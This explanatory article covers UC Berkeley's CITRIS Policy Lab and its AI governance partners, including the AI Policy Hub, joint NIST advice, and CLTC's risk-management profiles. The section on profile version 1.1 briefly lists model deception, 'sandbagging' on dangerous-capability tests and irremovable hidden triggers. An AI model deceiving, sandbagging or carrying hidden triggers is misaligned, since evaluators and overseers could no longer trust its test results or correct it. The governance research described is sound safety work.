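# The CITRIS Policy Lab and UC Berkeley's other AI governance centers

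## What is the CITRIS Policy Lab, and which other Berkeley centers work on AI governance?

The CITRIS Policy Lab is a University of California technology policy program based at UC Berkeley. Its researchers study what rules governments and companies should set for technologies such as artificial intelligence, social media and broadband, and they share that work with legislators and officials. CITRIS, the research institute that runs the lab, founded it in 2018 and renamed it CITRIS Tech Policy in 2025.

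Five other Berkeley organizations also work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. They are the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Goldman School of Public Policy, the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. The Lab has called all five partners or collaborators, but the relationships range from sharing a fellowship program to being named on a list. Several of them were through Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the Lab from late 2018 until 2025.

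### A policy program inside a technology institute

CITRIS is short for the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society. It was one of four multicampus Institutes for Science and Innovation that Governor Gray Davis announced on December 4, 2000, to work on large social problems and find commercial uses for the results. It has had its headquarters at Berkeley from the start, with partner campuses at Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz (CITRIS, 2020). In 2016 it added "and the Banatao Institute" to its full name, after the donors Dado and Maria Banatao.

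CITRIS mostly builds things. CITRIS's *Mission and History* lists seed grants for research, a nanofabrication laboratory, an invention workshop and more than 70 startup companies. A 2024 UC Davis job advertisement, *Director, Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS)*, put the number of faculty involved at more than 418, in fields from engineering to social science.

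The Lab grew out of a smaller line of work on civic technology. In an early 2024 profile of Nonnecke for the University of California, Karen Vo traced that work to a postdoctoral position Nonnecke took at Berkeley after finishing a doctorate in 2013. There Nonnecke worked with Camille Crittenden, then deputy director of CITRIS, and engineering professor Ken Goldberg. In 2014 the three built the California Report Card with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor. Residents used it to grade the state on issues such as health care and the cost of education. Nonnecke told Vo that the team had in effect built a recommender system, software that chooses what to show people, and that seeing its influence led to an interest in how platforms should be governed.

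CITRIS made Nonnecke the Lab's first director in late 2018, as the postdoctoral appointment ended. According to Vo, the Lab was meant to give researchers a way to engage with policymakers by helping to draft bills and briefing the California legislature and the US Congress. In February 2019, Nonnecke and Costas Spanos, then the director of CITRIS, went to Washington to introduce the Lab to members of Congress. Officially, CITRIS says only that it founded the Lab "in recognition of the increasing role policy plays in technology".

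AI is only one part of the Lab's work. CITRIS lists seven research areas for the Lab, and only one, "responsible AI", has AI in its name. It covers the development and use of fair, accountable and trustworthy systems. Another, computational propaganda, covers automated propaganda and harassment campaigns on social media. The other five are digital inclusion (chiefly fair access to broadband), digital tools for democratic participation, public uses of blockchain, health, and the environment.

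The Lab attributed its place in a four-campus institute, rather than in Berkeley's law or policy school, to CITRIS's breadth. CITRIS Policy Lab's *About* describes CITRIS as "uniquely positioned" to lead in policy research because its technical work already crosses disciplines, and Nonnecke made much the same case to Vo. That argument is reasonable, though any host would probably make it. A simpler explanation is that both of the Lab's founders, Nonnecke and Crittenden, already worked at CITRIS.

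The Lab involves all four CITRIS campuses, but not equally. Of the eleven faculty advisory board members listed on an older CITRIS staff page, seven are from Berkeley, two from Davis, and one each from Merced and Santa Cruz. Students from all four campuses can apply for the Lab's courses and fellowships, whereas a Berkeley school would have less reason to open its programs to the other campuses. But at least on AI, the research centers the Lab has dealt with have mostly been those at Berkeley.

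The Lab's position also left it with few resources of its own. CITRIS's *Job Opportunity*, an undated notice for the director's post, describes a full-time administrative job under a principal investigator, the faculty member formally responsible for a research program. The director would also run a second CITRIS program, Tech for Social Good. The notice assigns 10 percent of the director's time to seeking funding and 7.5 percent to collaborating with other programs and departments. Nonnecke's professorship came from the Goldman School. A unit set up this way probably needed partners more than a school with its own faculty and degrees would have.

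### The five other bodies

**The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC)** is part of Berkeley's School of Information, which set it up in 2015, according to Cybil Portal's online directory entry *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC)*. Ann Cleaveland is its executive director, according to Aspen Digital's *Ann Cleaveland*, and Andrew Reddie of the School of Information joined as a faculty co-director in 2022. CLTC's AI work focuses on standards and security, and its AI Security Initiative does most of it. In February 2026 the initiative published a 67-page set of risk-management standards for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) lists six authors, starting with Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman.

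It is less clear which of those two now runs the initiative. *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists Newman as director, while Madkour claims the same title in *Nada Madkour*, an online profile. Neither source is dated. Madkour is the better guess, since people tend to keep their own profiles current.

**The Goldman School of Public Policy**, one of Berkeley's professional schools, contributes to AI governance by training people who will work in or close to government. David C. Wilson became dean in July 2021, according to Volcker Alliance's *David C. Wilson*, and was still writing as dean in the school's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). That report lists 305 graduate students and 101 summer internships, 22 percent of them in government. The school has run its Tech Policy Initiative, a program of teaching, fellowships and research, with the Lab. CITRIS Policy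 Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy*, a guide to the field on campus, also lists an eight-month executive fellowship in applied technology policy that the school offers with the School of Information.

**The Berkeley Center for Law and Technology (BCLT)** is the law school's focal point for teaching, research and conferences on law and technology, according to IAM's *Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT)*, an entry from an intellectual property publication. Its traditional strength is intellectual property, but it now also lists AI, social media and computer crime among its subjects. Berkeley Center for Law & Technology's *BCLT Faculty*, from its 2022–23 bulletin, lists 18 full-time law professors as its directors, so someone whose biography calls them a "co-director" of BCLT is one of a large group.

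**The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)** does technical research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably act in people's interests. Its director is Stuart Russell, a professor in Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, according to the University of California's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. CHAI's researchers mostly study how engineers should design AI systems, while staff at the other four centers study what rules the designers and users should follow.

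**The College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (CDSS)**, led by dean Jennifer Chayes, is far larger than any of the research centers. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists the departments of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, along with institutes for biomedicine, materials and the environment. "AI and society" is one of the report's four areas of impact, along with student programs, health and climate. The college mainly does computing education and research, and governance is a small share of that work.

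These bodies overlap enough that a count of "partners" can mislead. CLTC is part of the School of Information, which is affiliated with CDSS, so a project between the Lab and CLTC is indirectly connected to CDSS even if CDSS never agreed to it. CDSS also lists Russell's home department as its own. Deirdre Mulligan, a faculty director of BCLT, is a professor in both the law school and the School of Information. The School of Information has some connection to almost all of the five bodies, though it is not one of them.

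The AI Policy Hub, a one-year fellowship for Berkeley graduate students, is a good example of the counting problem. The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025) lists the Hub as housed at both the Lab and CLTC's AI Security Initiative. It also lists CDSS "and its affiliated School of Information", CHAI, BCLT, the College of Engineering and the Goldman School as collaborators, but doesn't specify what any of them contributed.

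### One director, several posts

By the time of Vo's profile, Nonnecke held a post at three of the six bodies and helped to run a program with a fourth:

- director of the Lab
- associate research professor at the Goldman School, and head of its Tech Policy Initiative
- co-director of the AI Policy Hub, the program with CLTC
- faculty co-director at BCLT, a title that Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* confirms

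Nonnecke also led Our Better Web, a campus program on online harms, and sat on the University of California's AI Council. Overlapping roles like these make cooperation easier, because the same person can speak for both sides. They also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether two institutions are working together or just share a professor.

Nonnecke left Berkeley in the first half of 2025 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. CITRIS's news list still presented Nonnecke as part of CITRIS on January 31. ALA Annual's *ACRL President's Program* (2025), which covers a June 28 talk at the American Library Association's conference, lists Nonnecke as senior director of policy at the advocacy group and puts the Lab, Goldman School, BCLT and AI Policy Hub posts in the past tense. Nonnecke was apparently still directing Our Better Web. Americans for Responsible Innovation's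 *Brandie Nonnecke* also lists the Lab, BCLT and Goldman School posts as former. Russell appears on the group's team pages too, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stuart Russell*, but that connection is outside the university and doesn't commit CHAI or the Lab to anything.

CITRIS renamed the lab at about the same time. It still used "Policy Lab" in a headline on March 26, 2025, but had switched to "CITRIS Tech Policy" by August 8, when it advertised a graduate short course. Two weeks later, it invited students and staff to a reception held by the initiative "formerly known as the CITRIS Policy Lab". The wording of the stated mission barely changed.

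The Lab's director is now Crittenden, who co-founded it and has worked at CITRIS since 2012. CITRIS once advertised the directorship as a full-time job, but Crittenden holds it while also serving as executive director of the whole institute. CITRIS's *Camille Crittenden* lists a past position at the law school's Human Rights Center and a current seat on the university's AI Council, but no current post at the Goldman School or BCLT. The program ran its first graduate short course in autumn 2025, arranged student fellowships with state departments that December, and was advertising another graduate course in July 2026.

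### Four kinds of tie

When a Berkeley center announces that it is "partnering" with another, it may mean any of four arrangements that differ in who has promised what.

A **jointly run program** commits its partner institutions more firmly when each has its own person in charge. CITRIS and CLTC announced the AI Policy Hub together in March 2022, and each supplied a co-director, Nonnecke for the Lab and Newman for CLTC. If either leaves, that institution has to find a replacement or visibly drop the program. The Tech Policy Initiative, which the Lab launched with the Goldman School, is less sturdy. CITRIS's *Policy Lab partners with UC Berkeley Goldman School of Public Policy* named one leader, Nonnecke, who came to hold posts at both. The Lab's project with BCLT on AI and platforms falls in between, because CITRIS named a law professor, Tejas Narechania, as co-leader.

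A **shared appointment** commits a person, not the organizations, and the tie lasts only as long as that person holds both jobs. The Goldman School took on obligations to Nonnecke as a research professor, but the appointment created none to the Lab. Seats on advisory boards are a weaker tie of the same kind. The Lab's older staff page lists Sonia Katyal, a co-director of BCLT, as a faculty adviser and Newman as an affiliated scholar, but neither listing obliged BCLT or CLTC to do anything.

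**Co-authorship** also commits only the people who sign the work. University announcements tend to blur this. In January 2025, CITRIS ran the headline "Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics" over a summary that credited Nonnecke with co-authoring the guidelines. When a center publishes a document under its own name, as CLTC did with its standards for AI agents, it stakes its reputation too, but a co-author's employer elsewhere on campus does not.

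A **co-hosted event** commits institutions only for as long as it lasts. The Lab co-hosted Berkeley's first Tech Policy Summit, a one-day meeting in March 2024, according to CITRIS's *Shaping Technology Policy*. The Lab, the Goldman School and the School of Information put on a Tech Policy Week from October 20 to 23, 2025, according to CITRIS's *UC Berkeley to celebrate inaugural Tech Policy Week*. Sharing a program of talks takes little effort from a center, but the Lab and the Goldman School were hosting together without a shared director, at least three months after Nonnecke had left.

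## What did the Lab and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity produce together?

The Lab and CLTC jointly ran the AI Policy Hub fellowship, in which 18 students took part between 2022 and 2025. Their researchers also co-wrote a series of documents on how AI developers should manage risk. CLTC did most of the work on the documents. The Lab contributed one author, Nonnecke, and seems to have had no part in the most recent document, which came out after Nonnecke left Berkeley.

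### The AI Policy Hub

In March 2022, CITRIS and CLTC announced the Hub, which would train researchers to develop policies and rules for AI. They planned to begin work that spring and bring in the first students in the autumn.

At least some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The institute supported the Hub from its launch, according to *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, a CITRIS retrospective from March 2026.

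Each year the co-directors, Nonnecke and Jessica Newman, took on six Berkeley graduate students, who each researched a topic in AI policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's description of the grant, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), the fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, training sessions, and introductions to outside experts and policymakers. Although the Lab belongs to a four-campus institute, only Berkeley students could join, which made the Hub look more like a CLTC program than a CITRIS one in that respect.

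The year ended with a public symposium where the fellows presented their work. Stuart Russell and the law professor Pamela Samuelson gave the keynotes at the first, on April 20, 2023, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*. Ken Goldberg, the engineer who had worked with Nonnecke on the California Report Card, gave one of the keynotes in 2024. The 2025 keynote speaker was Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired* who was then in Berkeley's separate fellowship for technology policy professionals.

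Both centers called the Hub interdisciplinary, but this was truer in some years than in others. Five of the six fellows in 2023–24 were doctoral students in electrical engineering and computer sciences, and the sixth was in the School of Information, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows*. The 2024–25 group was broader. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows* lists four doctoral students, a master's student and a law student, and the CITRIS Policy Lab later summarized what each of them presented in April 2025:

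- Syomantak Chaudhuri (electrical engineering and computer sciences) worked on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results computed from personal data so that nobody can work out much about any one person. More noise protects people better but makes the results less accurate. Chaudhuri looked at how users could choose their own level of privacy without making the model unreliable.
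- Jaiden Fairoze (electrical engineering and computer sciences) studied cryptographic methods for verifying where an AI system came from.
- Mengyu Han (Goldman School) examined how to collect reports of AI incidents, so that policymakers have evidence of what goes wrong.
- Audrey Mitchell (School of Law) examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings.
- Ezinne Nwankwo (electrical engineering and computer sciences) wrote guidance on the responsible use of data-driven tools in social services.
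- Laura Pathak (School of Social Welfare) studied how to involve the people affected by an AI system in its development and use.

Some of these projects were much closer to a policy decision than others. Courts and social service agencies already have to decide whether to use AI tools, so Mitchell's and Nwankwo's advice had an obvious audience. Fairoze's work is more likely to matter later, if at all. It could matter if a law required companies to disclose where an AI system came from, since that law would be hard to enforce without some way to check their disclosures.

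Over three years the Hub had 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. In its retrospective, CITRIS also credits the fellows with helping "to embed technical defense into national policy", but it doesn't name the fellow or the policy, and refers readers to CLTC for details of the research. The Hub's best-documented product so far is therefore the training it gave its fellows.

The Hub has probably stopped, although CITRIS has not announced a closure. The retrospective refers to the three cohorts in the past tense, and it came out eleven months after the third cohort's symposium. In June 2026, CITRIS's list of the Lab's latest events still included that April 2025 symposium but no later one. The Hub was housed in CLTC's AI Security Initiative, but *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, UC Berkeley's early 2026 advertisement for the head of that program, doesn't list the Hub among the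 director's duties.

CITRIS gives no explanation. Nonnecke's departure is an obvious possible reason, since it came at about the time the third cohort finished. The grant may also have run out.

### Joint advice to NIST

Researchers at the two centers worked together before the Hub existed. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. When it asked for comments, Nonnecke, Newman and CLTC researcher Anthony Barrett sent recommendations.

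A year later, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) offered NIST draft passages on catastrophic risks that it could insert into the framework. Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke wrote the paper with Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley machine learning researcher. NIST had said it was open to covering catastrophic risks but needed practical steps instead of general principles. The group assumed that the agency might lack the staff or money to write those steps itself.

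The draft covered four subjects:

- how developers should look for unintended uses and misuses of a system
- how to include possible catastrophes in a risk assessment
- how to identify and reduce harms to human rights
- how to report risks to people outside the company

The authors built on NIST's existing documents. To rate how bad an outcome would be, for example, they took a scale from NIST's guide to risk assessment and added a list of factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic. This was sensible because an agency can accept an addition to its own table more easily than a new method. They also required each piece of guidance to be compatible with existing standards, affordable for developers and likely to stay usable for ten years.

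Barrett and colleagues gave two reasons why voluntary guidance is worth this much effort. Insurers and courts may treat following it as evidence of reasonable care, as can happen with NIST's cybersecurity guidance. Governments also sometimes turn voluntary standards into binding rules for particular industries. Both outcomes are plausible, but they depend on later decisions by insurers, courts and governments.

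NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and apparently adopted little of the paper's detail. A revision of the paper the next month said that the framework "helpfully prompts consideration" of risks to society as a whole, but that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. The revision opens with a note for readers sent there by another document, which it doesn't identify, for help with identifying and rating impacts. The note suggests that someone had cited the paper for that purpose or was about to.

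By the autumn of 2023, three of the four, Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman, were asking for more than voluntary guidance. In a policy brief addressed to lawmakers in the United States and the European Union, they called on governments to require developers of advanced AI to follow suitable risk-management standards, to ensure that general-purpose systems are adequately tested before release, and to penalize companies that don't comply, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*.

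### The risk-management profile

The 2022 paper also recommended that NIST publish a separate "profile" for general-purpose AI. A NIST profile adapts a general framework to one technology or industry. The paper mentioned that its authors might draft some of the guidance themselves, and in 2023 CLTC published version 1.0 of a profile by the same four people and two others. NIST released its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. The two projects are separate, though the Berkeley group later copied some of NIST's recommendations into its own document.

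Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* mainly for the few companies that build the largest general-purpose models, which other developers can adapt to many tasks. The profile excludes small, single-purpose systems but covers models that a company keeps for its own staff, because anyone with access could misuse those too.

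NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and each function into numbered subcategories. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley went through the subcategories by number, explaining how each applies to general-purpose models and adding advice where NIST's seemed too generic. Measure 2.9, for instance, is about whether people can explain a model's behavior. Barrett and colleagues point out that current methods can't reliably show whether training has left a hidden fault in a model's alignment. They advise developers to record that risk and keep tracking it even though they can't measure it.

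Following the entire profile would be a lot of work, so the authors picked out nine steps as the minimum:

| NIST function | What it covers | Minimum steps for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Take on the risk-management tasks it is best placed to do; report risks to customers, regulators, users and affected communities |
| Map | Identifying risks in context | Set limits on acceptable risk; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
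| Measure | Rating how trustworthy a system is | Have "red teams" attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses; track important risks that nobody can yet measure |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to reduce, avoid or accept | Review all of these steps before major decisions to go ahead; apply controls such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale |

The review before major decisions may be the most demanding step, because it could require the developer to stop. The paper repeats NIST's position that a developer facing unacceptable risks should safely halt development and deployment until it can manage them. But the developer sets its own risk limits and no outside body enforces them, so a company with loose limits could follow the step and rarely have to stop.

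Barrett and colleagues are firmer about models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. They advise developers to start with restricted access and release the weights only after enough time without serious problems, because a developer can't withdraw a model once other people have copies. They accept that openness lets more people examine and use a model, but argue that companies can provide many of the same benefits in other ways, such as releasing smaller models.

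Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 the authors shifted the focus from finished AI systems to the underlying models. They also wrote more about several risks:

- manipulation and deception by models
- "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities
- models' awareness of their own situation
- disruption to jobs
- hidden triggers that developers may be unable to remove from a model

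They added advice on auditing training data and protecting model weights as well, along with a short introductory guide.

Part of the update went out of date almost immediately. Version 1.1, released in January 2025, listed the reporting duties that US developers had under Executive Order 14110, which the White House rescinded on January 20. The text had been finished before then, so it mentions the rescission only in a footnote.

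Version 1.1 has eight authors, six of whom are listed under the AI Security Initiative: Barrett, Newman, Nada Madkour, Evan R. Murphy, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman. Hendrycks is listed under the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and Nonnecke under both the CITRIS Policy Lab and the Goldman School. CLTC published the profile, which thanks CLTC's executive director, Ann Cleaveland, for hosting the work. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded it. This suggests that CLTC led the project and that the Lab's contribution was Nonnecke's own work. The CITRIS headline was fair in saying that the Lab helped.

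The profile's effect is harder to judge. The authors say they received comments on drafts from companies, governments, academics and civil society groups, including organizations that build large models. They also tried out the guidance retrospectively on existing models. This is good evidence that they consulted others and made some effort to check that the guidance is usable, but it doesn't show that any company manages risk this way. CITRIS's notice about version 1.1 doesn't name a company or regulator that uses the guidance.

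The profile may have more influence as a reference than as a standard that companies formally adopt. A companion document matches the profile's advice to the EU's AI Act and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. A compliance team could use that document as a checklist without saying so. CLTC can also influence standards more directly through the director of its AI Security Initiative. UC Berkeley's job advertisement for the position sets aside 10 percent of the director's time for outside policy and standards bodies, such as NIST's AI consortium and working groups of the International Organization for Standardization.

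### The profile for AI agents

In version 1.1, the authors listed AI agents among the subjects to address later. They thought agents carried serious risks but that the technology was too new for much practical advice. They quoted Anthropic's warning that the ability of its model Claude to operate a computer was "still experimental".

In February 2026, CLTC published a separate profile for AI agents. Its premise, according to PPC Land, is that guidance written for models isn't enough for systems that make decisions independently, set intermediate goals and delegate tasks to other agents. The general-purpose profile is mainly for companies that build models, while the newer one also covers the businesses that buy agents and the people who use them.

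Five of the six authors had worked on version 1.1 for the AI Security Initiative: Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson and Murphy. The sixth, Charlotte Yuan, was not an author of the earlier profile. Barrett, Hendrycks and Nonnecke are not authors this time. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026) is at least one research paper that cites the profile, which it lists as a CLTC technical report.

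The Lab appears to have played no part in the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, a notice for the online launch on February 11, lists Raman as presenter and Madkour as moderator. The panelists were Jackson and people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum. The closest connection is that Newman is listed as an affiliated scholar of the Lab.

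The launch notice is further evidence that Madkour now runs the AI Security Initiative. It describes Madkour as a senior researcher, and UC Berkeley planned to start reviewing applications for the director's job on March 17, about five weeks later. The profile listing Madkour as director must therefore be more recent than the launch, and the CNAS biography of Newman is almost certainly out of date. If so, neither of the people who ran the Hub still holds the post they held then.

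## What does the Lab share with the public policy school and the law school?

Nonnecke also led most of the Lab's work with Berkeley's policy and law schools. With the Goldman School, the Lab ran a fellowship for working professionals and co-hosted two summits on technology policy. With BCLT, it launched a project on AI and online platforms that rarely appears in CITRIS's own news. The fellowship and the summits don't seem to have continued into 2026. Since Nonnecke left, the Lab has mostly taught graduate courses and placed students in California state departments.

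### The Tech Policy Initiative

The Lab and the Goldman School probably launched the Tech Policy Initiative in late 2022. CITRIS's announcement has no date, but the initiative's first call for fellows, reposted on fundsforNGOs, a website that advertises grants and fellowships, closed on January 18, 2023. CITRIS described the partnership as building on years of joint work on AI, digital inclusion and data privacy.

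The organizers divided the initiative into education, joint research, and "changemaker engagement", meaning work with governments and companies on responsible technology. They wanted to train policy leaders who understood technology and technologists who understood policy. The research goals ranged from disinformation and cybersecurity to climate change, global poverty and homelessness. Almost any course or talk would have served one of these goals, so they don't help much in judging whether the initiative worked. The fellowship is a better test because the organizers specified what the fellows had to do.

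The two partners also supported TecHype, a video and podcast series that Nonnecke started in 2023 to correct common misunderstandings about new technologies. According to Vo, Stuart Russell was a guest. Tech Policy Press now describes the series in the past tense, so it has apparently ended.

### The Tech Policy Fellows

The UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellows program let professionals spend up to a year on a research project without moving to Berkeley. For 2024–25, applicants sent a proposal of no more than two pages, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application*. Possible subjects included the responsible use of AI, large-scale content moderation and the relationship between European and American technology rules. Students could not apply.

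Fellows met by video every two weeks to comment on each other's research, and they had to publish a research article or white paper on the Lab's website. They got a Berkeley email address, mentors, a workshop on writing policy memos and opinion pieces, and chances to speak in classes, but no pay. The lack of pay probably kept the program cheap to run, but it made the fellowship harder to accept for a freelance journalist than for someone with a salary from a large company, even though the organizers wanted people from many sectors.

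The program grew quickly. The first call offered up to six places, but at least eight people held the title of inaugural fellow by March 2024. They included Alexandra Belias of Google DeepMind, Yoel Roth, who had run trust and safety at Twitter, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team at Microsoft that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. The next class had 25 fellows. CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows* groups them under five themes:

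- AI in public services (six fellows)
- comparisons of policies and standards (five)
- content moderation (five)
- human rights (five)
- improving diversity in AI (four)

Gideon Lichfield, the former *Wired* editor who gave the keynote at the AI Policy Hub's last symposium, was in the public services group.

The 2024–25 fellows presented their research at Berkeley on October 23, 2025. UC Berkeley's *Tech Policy Fellows Project Showcase* lists their topics as digital rights, content moderation, data privacy, effects on labor and AI policy. At least some fellows therefore completed work through the program, but it is much less clear how many of the 25 published the required paper, or whether any government or company acted on one.

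There may not have been another class of fellows after 2024–25. CITRIS announced the 25 fellows in August 2024, and *Policy*, its dated list of policy news, listed no later class as of late November 2026. The fellows who presented in October 2025, when a new class would normally have been starting, were still those from 2024–25.

The program is easy to confuse with the Executive Fellowship in Applied Technology Policy, which the Goldman School runs with the School of Information, not the Lab. The executive program is for "distinguished leaders", whereas the CITRIS Policy Lab describes its fellows as early- to mid-career professionals. Kirsten Rulf, one of the first Tech Policy Fellows, was more senior than that description suggests. She was a partner at Boston Consulting Group and had advised two German chancellors. The hosts held a joint reception for both groups in October 2025, though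 UC Berkeley's *Tech Policy Fellows Reception* lists a different pair of hosts for each program.

### Two summits

The Lab, the Goldman School and the School of Information hosted Berkeley's first Tech Policy Summit on March 7, 2024. CLTC, BCLT, the AI Policy Hub and the journalism school co-sponsored it, according to CITRIS's *Inaugural Tech Policy Summit addresses AI governance, ethical tech*. The day ended with Nonnecke leading the Tech Integrity Awards, a ceremony for people and organizations that promote responsible technology.

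The CITRIS Policy Lab (2024) published biographies of 32 speakers, including Russell, Pamela Samuelson, and CLTC's Jessica Newman and Andrew Reddie. Counting the Goldman School, which had many speakers, four of the five Berkeley bodies had someone on the program. The outside guests were mostly from industry, the press and Europe, and included Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's digital envoy to the United States, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. None of the 32 speakers was a sitting California legislator.

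The organizers meant the summit to be annual. CITRIS's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy Summit* called it the "first annual" one, and the terms of the 2024–25 fellowship included attending another in the spring. But no spring 2025 summit appears in CITRIS's news. The next one took place on October 23, 2025, after Nonnecke had left. It had the same three hosts as in 2024 and was the last day of Berkeley's first Tech Policy Week.

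The second summit lasted half a day and was much more about California. CITRIS's *Summit caps UC Berkeley’s first Tech Policy Week* lists three speakers from state government:

- Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan spoke about protecting children online and holding technology companies responsible for the environmental effects of their data centers.
- State Senator Tom Umberg discussed data security, digital equity and AI governance as areas where the two parties could work together.
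- Randi Michel, Governor Gavin Newsom's senior adviser for technology, described how state agencies were using technology in their operations and services.

One panel reviewed surveys of Californians' views on technology companies, privacy and AI. Another covered recent state bills on privacy, transparency and online safety. Its panelists also discussed what they wanted next, including protections for workers and ways to hold companies accountable for their algorithms.

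Other sessions that week dealt with AI more directly. UC Berkeley's *Tech Policy Week* lists one on AI risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer or regulator should step in, and another titled "Bigger, Better Ambitions for AI". Another session covered creative work in the digital age. The Lab's talk on the opening day was about ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and has little to do with AI.

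The Lab does not seem to have hosted either the summit or the week again in 2026. CITRIS promoted both earlier summits, but its policy news had no announcement or report of another by late November 2026. The Goldman School or the School of Information could have held a similar event without the Lab.

### The law school's AI project

On January 25, 2023, CITRIS announced the Artificial Intelligence, Platforms, and Society Project, the Lab's main venture with BCLT. Nonnecke and law professor Tejas Narechania were to lead it.

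The project was meant to give students, academics, practitioners and technology companies an independent forum for discussing how to develop and use AI responsibly. It was also meant to help practicing attorneys follow AI governance, decide where AI tools were useful in their work, and use those tools ethically. The help for attorneys was more distinctive, because Berkeley already had several places to discuss responsible AI. It also suited BCLT, which had closer links to the legal profession than the Lab did.

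It is unclear what came of either plan. The launch is the only headline about the project in CITRIS's technology policy news from 2023 to 2026, though BCLT may well have held events that CITRIS did not report. BCLT was one of four co-sponsors of the 2024 summit, but the event had three other hosts, and there is no sign that the project organized any of it.

Even its name varies between sources. In early 2024, Vo called it a "center" with a roster of noted scholars. A biography of Nonnecke from the Berkeley AI Meetup, a local discussion group, called it a project that Nonnecke led as a co-director of BCLT. The project may have grown into a center, or people may have used the two words loosely.

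Nonnecke has since given up the post at the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT), leaving Narechania as the project's only original leader. CITRIS has not announced a replacement from the Lab. If the project is still active, it is probably now a BCLT program with no formal role for the Lab. BCLT would not have needed the Lab to keep the project going, since its 2022–23 bulletin already listed 19 classes on information technology.

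### Our Better Web

The Lab worked with both schools through Our Better Web, a program on disinformation and other online harms. In April 2022, CITRIS announced that Nonnecke would oversee the program. CITRIS's *Nonnecke to lead UC Berkeley’s "Our Better Web"* lists the partners as the law school, the journalism school, the computing division that later became CDSS, and the Center for Security in Politics. Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, directs that center at the Goldman School. Later descriptions also list the School of Information.

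The CITRIS Policy Lab's *Our Better Web* lists Nonnecke, Napolitano, law dean Erwin Chemerinsky, journalism dean Geeta Anand and Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, as its leaders. They were unusually senior for a campus program. A dean can commit a school in a way that an individual professor can't, but a dean's name on a web page doesn't mean that the school contributed staff or money.

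Our Better Web covered child safety and privacy as well as two AI subjects, recommendation algorithms and the biases that automated systems pick up from their data. Much of its early work was on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that gives websites some immunity for what their users post.

Our Better Web has clear products, unlike the BCLT project. One was a graduate journalism course, Digital Accountability, first taught in spring 2022 by audio journalists Queena Kim and Aaron Glantz. Students from the journalism, information, law and policy schools worked in teams on audio stories about Section 230 and disinformation, including four-minute segments for National Public Radio. For one story, a law student and a Goldman School student investigated disinformation in Spanish.

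The other product was a database of every federal bill that would amend, repeal or reform Section 230. The Lab launched it on April 20, 2022, and was responsible for maintaining it. It is one of the more useful results of these partnerships, probably because a legislative aide or reporter could use it without needing to know which Berkeley center made it.

Nonnecke seems to have kept the program for a time after leaving Berkeley, but CITRIS has not reported on it since.

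### Courses and state fellowships since 2025

In autumn 2025, the Lab started Tech Policy Design, a graduate short course for students from all four CITRIS campuses. It ran until February 2026, with nine meetings and a group project, and students received $1,000 toward travel and participation, according to CITRIS's *Apply now* notice from August 2025. David Evan Harris, a scholar affiliated with the Lab, was the lead instructor, and Crittenden was one of the advisers.

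The course ended in Sacramento on February 3, 2026. Assemblymembers Josh Lowenthal and Chris Ward spoke about regulating technology, and the students then presented their proposals to staff from three legislative committees, two of which handle privacy and consumer protection. CITRIS groups the proposals into three areas:

- online safety and the accountability of platforms
- the use of software to monitor and manage workers
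- prices set by algorithms

The committee staff gave the students useful feedback on how relevant and feasible their ideas were. Talking to staff is also a more direct way to reach lawmakers than posting a white paper on a website. But CITRIS does not mention any bill that came from the proposals.

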